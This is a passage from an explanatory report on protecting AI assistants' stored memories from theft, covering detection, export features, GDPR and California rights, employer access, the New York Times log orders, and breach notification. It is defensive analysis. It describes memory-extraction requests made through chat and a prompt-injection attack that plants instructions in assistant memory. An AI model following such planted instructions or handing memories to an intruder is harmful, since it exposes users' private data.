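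A provider that watches many accounts can do best by judging tools and staff instead of users. With 5,000 connected tools and the same false-alarm rate, it gets five false alarms a day, and each tool leaves evidence in every account it touches. A tool that reads selectively is therefore hard to detect from one account but much easier to detect from thousands. Suppose honest weather services accidentally receive a health item from 1 per cent of their users. A service with 10,000 users should then receive about 100, and chance would rarely push that above 130. A hostile service of the same size that collects one health item from 3 per cent of its users will have 300, far too many to be an accident.

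### What nobody has measured on real traffic

The figures for 10 million accounts are assumptions, because providers haven't published the numbers needed to replace them. The most useful data would be the distribution of how much of their own store honest users and their agents read in a day, a week and a year. The average matters less than the top 0.1 per cent, since those users determine where a threshold can go. There are also no published counts of how often people do yearly reviews or move to another assistant, or of how many accounts thieves read in bulk.

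Researchers can't easily fill this gap with invented sessions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 legitimate sessions with no false alarms, and *NEXUS* had 25 legitimate sessions. The sessions also have to resemble real use. The human conversations used for Wang and colleagues' sequence detector came from people questioning document collections, who may behave quite differently from people talking to an assistant they have used for years. Of the 15 evaluation studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only one focused on attacks that work across many queries.

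Providers could measure false alarms without publishing anyone's memories. They could run a detector silently for a month, ask a sample of flagged users whether they had accessed the memories themselves, and report the rates for heavy and light users separately. They should also report how often two signals go off together in honest accounts, since the value of a second signal depends on it. Detection rates are harder to measure, because a provider doesn't know about the thefts it missed. It could estimate them by hiring testers to extract memory from consenting users' accounts, using slow and selective methods as well as the obvious ones, and recording how many items they got before the first alarm.

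## When may memory be exported, and by whom?

Someone who copies a whole memory store may be its owner, who in many countries has a legal right to a copy. Employers also have reasons to inspect work accounts, and courts and police can demand records from a provider. These lawful routes all move a lot of memory at once, which makes them attractive to thieves. People disagree about how hard they should be to use.

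### What users can download

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let personal users download their own data. The table summarises OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Chats and other account data | Chats and account data | Chats, uploads, generated media and Gems (custom assistants) |
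| Waiting time | Up to 7 days | A small delay | Usually the same day, sometimes a few days |
| Delivery | Link by email or text message | Link by email | Link by email, or a folder in Drive, Dropbox, OneDrive or Box |
| Link expires after | 24 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |

It is hard to tell how much memory these files contain. Anthropic includes memory as a separate file in Claude's archive, and MemoryPlugin, a company that makes memory tools, offers a viewer for it. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's exports no longer seem to include memory entries. Google's August 2026 privacy notice lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data Gemini collects, but the export guide mentions neither.

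Google has the strictest identity checks. It asks for the password again at download if the user hasn't entered it recently, may require a second step, and allows only five downloads of each archive. It may also delay or refuse a request that looks risky. According to a 2024 version of Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, the user has to confirm a download with a device or security key that has been on the account for at least seven days. Otherwise, Google may block the download for a week, after which the user can go ahead without the check. The block therefore only helps an owner who notices the attempt within that week.

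ChatGPT and Claude require users to be signed in to the account they used to request the export file. OpenAI says users may also need to verify that they own the account, but neither company's guide mentions re-entering the password.

### Copying memory through the chat

A much faster way to get memory out is to ask the assistant for it. Anthropic opened its memory import tool to free users in March 2026 to win customers from ChatGPT and Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the company supplies a request that the user pastes into the old assistant, asking for every stored memory in one block of text. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same method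 for Gemini, which also accepts whole chat archives of up to 5 GB each.

Asking the assistant for stored memories in chat is convenient for users, but the request is almost the same as the one an extraction attack makes. It also bypasses the protections on the official export, because the reply appears immediately in the chat window, without a download link or an email to the owner. A provider that protects only the official export therefore leaves the quickest route unprotected. Claude users can also copy their memories from the settings page.

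Importing memory also carries a risk, because users may transfer an instruction that a web page planted in the old assistant's memory, as in Rehberger's SpAIware attack. Claude lets users review the imported entries, which gives them a chance to spot the instruction.

### What the law gives the owner

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation processes about them. That includes conclusions about them as well as facts they supplied, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. Article 20 gives a narrower right to portability, which lets people receive the data they provided in a structured, machine-readable format and take it to another service, if the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract. EU regulators said in 2017 guidelines that "provided" data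 includes data observed from someone's use of a service, but not inferences from that data.

Here is how the two rights would probably apply to Ruth, the chemistry teacher.

| Memory item | Copy under Article 15 | Portable under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Teaches chemistry", which she typed | Yes | Yes |
| "Usually chats in the evening", from records of her use | Yes | Probably |
| "Manages diabetes", inferred from sweets and tape | Yes | Probably not |

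Ruth can therefore find out about the diabetes guess, even if the provider doesn't have to help her move it elsewhere. Loomba and Leong add that both the GDPR and California's privacy law let her have inaccurate data corrected. Showing her ChatGPT's memory summary probably wouldn't satisfy Article 15, because the summary can leave out details, as OpenAI acknowledges.

The rights belong to whoever the data describes, who isn't always the account owner. Ana's sister could in principle ask for the note about her nut allergy. To answer, the provider would have to search Ana's account for her sister, and an impostor could use such requests to find out what Ana has written. Under the GDPR, giving someone a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the provider would often have good grounds to refuse.

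Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. It mentions encryption and regular testing but doesn't prescribe a particular check on exports. A provider that gives Ana's file to a thief has broken its security duty and has not fulfilled her right of access. A provider normally has one month to answer a request, so a security delay of two days fits easily within the limit. It can also ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts.

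California's privacy regulations are more specific. Before a business discloses data in response to an access request, it must make a requester who has a password-protected account authenticate again. It must not send passwords, government ID numbers or financial account numbers, but it must say that it holds them. That ban would cover the database password that Garimella found in a student's memories. It is less clear whether every self-service download counts as an access request, but it would be odd to check identity less carefully for a download than for a written request for the same data.

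### What employers can see

Employers generally control work accounts. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* says that on team and enterprise plans, a designated Primary Owner manages users' accounts and can request their data, which may include their conversations. Only the Primary Owner can export the whole organisation's data, and the export excludes anything that users or retention settings have already deleted. Employees can export their own chats only if an owner allows it.

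Google's export tool can show administrators more than the employee saw. According to Google's *Export Gemini data*, Gemini writes three drafts for each prompt and normally displays one, but the export contains all three. If a hidden draft contains a wrong guess about someone's health, the employer could read it before the employee knows it exists.

Employers need some access because they may have to investigate a leak, keep evidence for a lawsuit or answer a customer's access request. But personal memories can end up in the same store. OpenAI doesn't offer self-service exports in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspaces, and advises people to download their data before they move a personal workspace into one. Anthropic lets people move a personal Claude account directly into an employer's workspace. Anyone who does so should first remove whatever they wouldn't want the Primary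 Owner to read.

A Primary Owner's login is also a much better target than an ordinary user's. In a company with 500 employees who each have 200 memory items, one request from that login could release 100,000 items.

### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

A court can order a provider to keep data, and can also order it to hand data over. OpenAI has faced both kinds of order since The New York Times sued it in December 2023 for using the newspaper's articles without permission.

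In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers' traffic, including chats that users had deleted. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that a few days later the court refused to reconsider, because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

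OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites. The parties also kept their duties under Rule 37(e) of the federal rules of civil procedure, which lets courts penalise a party that loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.

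OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data. This restriction is sensible, but for several months, when users pressed delete, OpenAI did not delete their data within the 30 days it normally promises.

The second dispute was over disclosure. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the news publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. In its brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million chats were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed the publishers' copyright. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant.

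Judge Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The other chats could still show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. The court accepted that users had a "sincere" interest in privacy but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting use of the evidence were sufficient safeguards. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying irrelevant chats.

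In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for penalties, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was protecting its users. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

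These orders covered logs of ChatGPT's output, not memory stores, but an answer can repeat memory items. The same reasoning could also apply to a memory store if it were relevant to a case. Removing names would then offer much less protection, since Ruth's four remarks never included her name but together still pointed to one person. Restrictions on who can read and copy the evidence would matter more.

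Police and courts can sometimes obtain chatbot logs without the provider's help. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) describes a Washington Post review of a dozen recent cases with chatbot logs in the court records. In many of them, the logs came from the user's own device. Exporting an archive to a laptop puts another copy on the device, where neither account filters nor bulk-access alarms protect it.

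### An intruder requests everything

Suppose malware copies Ana's login token on Monday morning. The thief can use her assistant but doesn't have her password, her phone or the login to her mailbox.

If the service checks only the session, the thief can request a full export, but the link goes to Ana's email. If Ana has connected her mailbox to the assistant, the thief may get around this obstacle by asking the assistant to find the message, so the service should keep its own security emails out of the assistant's reach. The thief can also skip the export and ask the assistant to write out its memories, which takes about a minute.

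A better service would combine several safeguards, including the read budget of 20 items a day described earlier.

| Time | What happens | Items the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The thief asks for all 200 memories. The service stops after 20 and asks for confirmation on Ana's phone. | 20 |
| Monday 9:05 | The thief requests a full export. The service asks for a separate confirmation. | 20 |
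| Monday 9:10 | The thief sends Ana a fake security warning, and she confirms the export by mistake. | 20 |
| Monday 9:11 | The service schedules the export for Wednesday. It notifies Ana by email and on her phone, naming the device that made the request. | 20 |
| Monday 18:30 | Ana reads the notice and cancels. The service ends every session and blocks exports for a week. | 20 |

The confirmation would have stopped the thief if Ana hadn't made a mistake, and the delay gave her time to correct it. Google already uses a delay for account recovery. *Why your account recovery request is delayed* explains that the delay lets the real owner refuse a request made by someone else. Google also schedules export archives two days ahead for users in its Advanced Protection Program.

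If Ana had missed both notices, the link should still have required confirmation at download, worked only once and expired within a day. A short expiry does little against a thief who is watching her mailbox, but it stops someone who finds the email months later.

Limits on each credential would also keep a thief from abusing scheduled exports. Google lets ordinary users schedule an export every two months for a year and send it to an outside storage service, so a thief who set that up could keep receiving Ana's chats long after losing the session. Google doesn't offer scheduled exports under Advanced Protection. Other services could allow each session or connected app one full export a month, require confirmation for every new destination, and cancel all schedules when the owner reports a theft.

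A second person should approve each export an administrator requests. The request should name the employees, the dates and the reason, so that an investigation into one employee doesn't release everyone's memories. The employer should normally tell the employees concerned, unless that would compromise an investigation. These controls don't stop malware on Ana's laptop from copying the file after she requests an export herself.

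### The 72 hours after a theft

If the thief does get the file, Article 33 of the GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the provider confirms the theft at 10 a.m. on Thursday, it has until 10 a.m. on Sunday. The duty can apply even if only one person's data is taken. It probably applies here even though the malware was on Ana's laptop, because the thief took the records from the provider's systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

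A company that stores memory on a customer's behalf has to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the regulator. The notice should describe the kinds of data, the approximate number of people affected and the likely consequences. The company can send these details in stages if the investigation takes longer. Without a record of which items left, it would have to assume that the thief took everything.

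When the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people affected. A stolen health inference could pose a high risk even if it is wrong, because an employer or insurer who sees "manages diabetes" may believe it. The people affected include those named in Ana's memories, but the provider may have no way to contact them, so Ana may have to warn them herself.

### Does extra checking trap users?

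The obvious objection is that providers benefit when leaving is difficult, and could call almost any obstacle a security measure. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, moving saved context is the main challenge in changing assistants. Gemini accepts up to five chat archives a day from its competitors, while ChatGPT may take a week to produce one. The delay doesn't prove bad faith, because assembling an archive can take time, but a user who wants to leave will notice the difference. A legal right to portability doesn't guarantee a convenient import. In April 2026, Google's import tool wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have that right.

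Real security measures can be told apart from lock-in by whether they stop a thief. Confirmation on a phone takes Ana ten seconds and stops most people who have only her login token. A two-day delay barely inconveniences her, since she can keep using the old assistant in the meantime. By contrast, leaving memory items out of the file, or supplying them in a format that other assistants can't read, does nothing to stop a thief. A week's delay on the official export also protects very little if the assistant will print the same memories in a chat.

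A fair rule would let owners read and correct individual memories without extra checks, require confirmation for a full list, and reserve the delay for the complete archive. The provider should state the maximum delay in advance and let owners with a strong second factor skip it. It could also publish how long exports take, how many people abandon them, and how many requests owners cancel as fraudulent. If many people abandon exports but owners almost never cancel one as fraudulent, the delay is probably helping the provider keep customers more than it is preventing theft.
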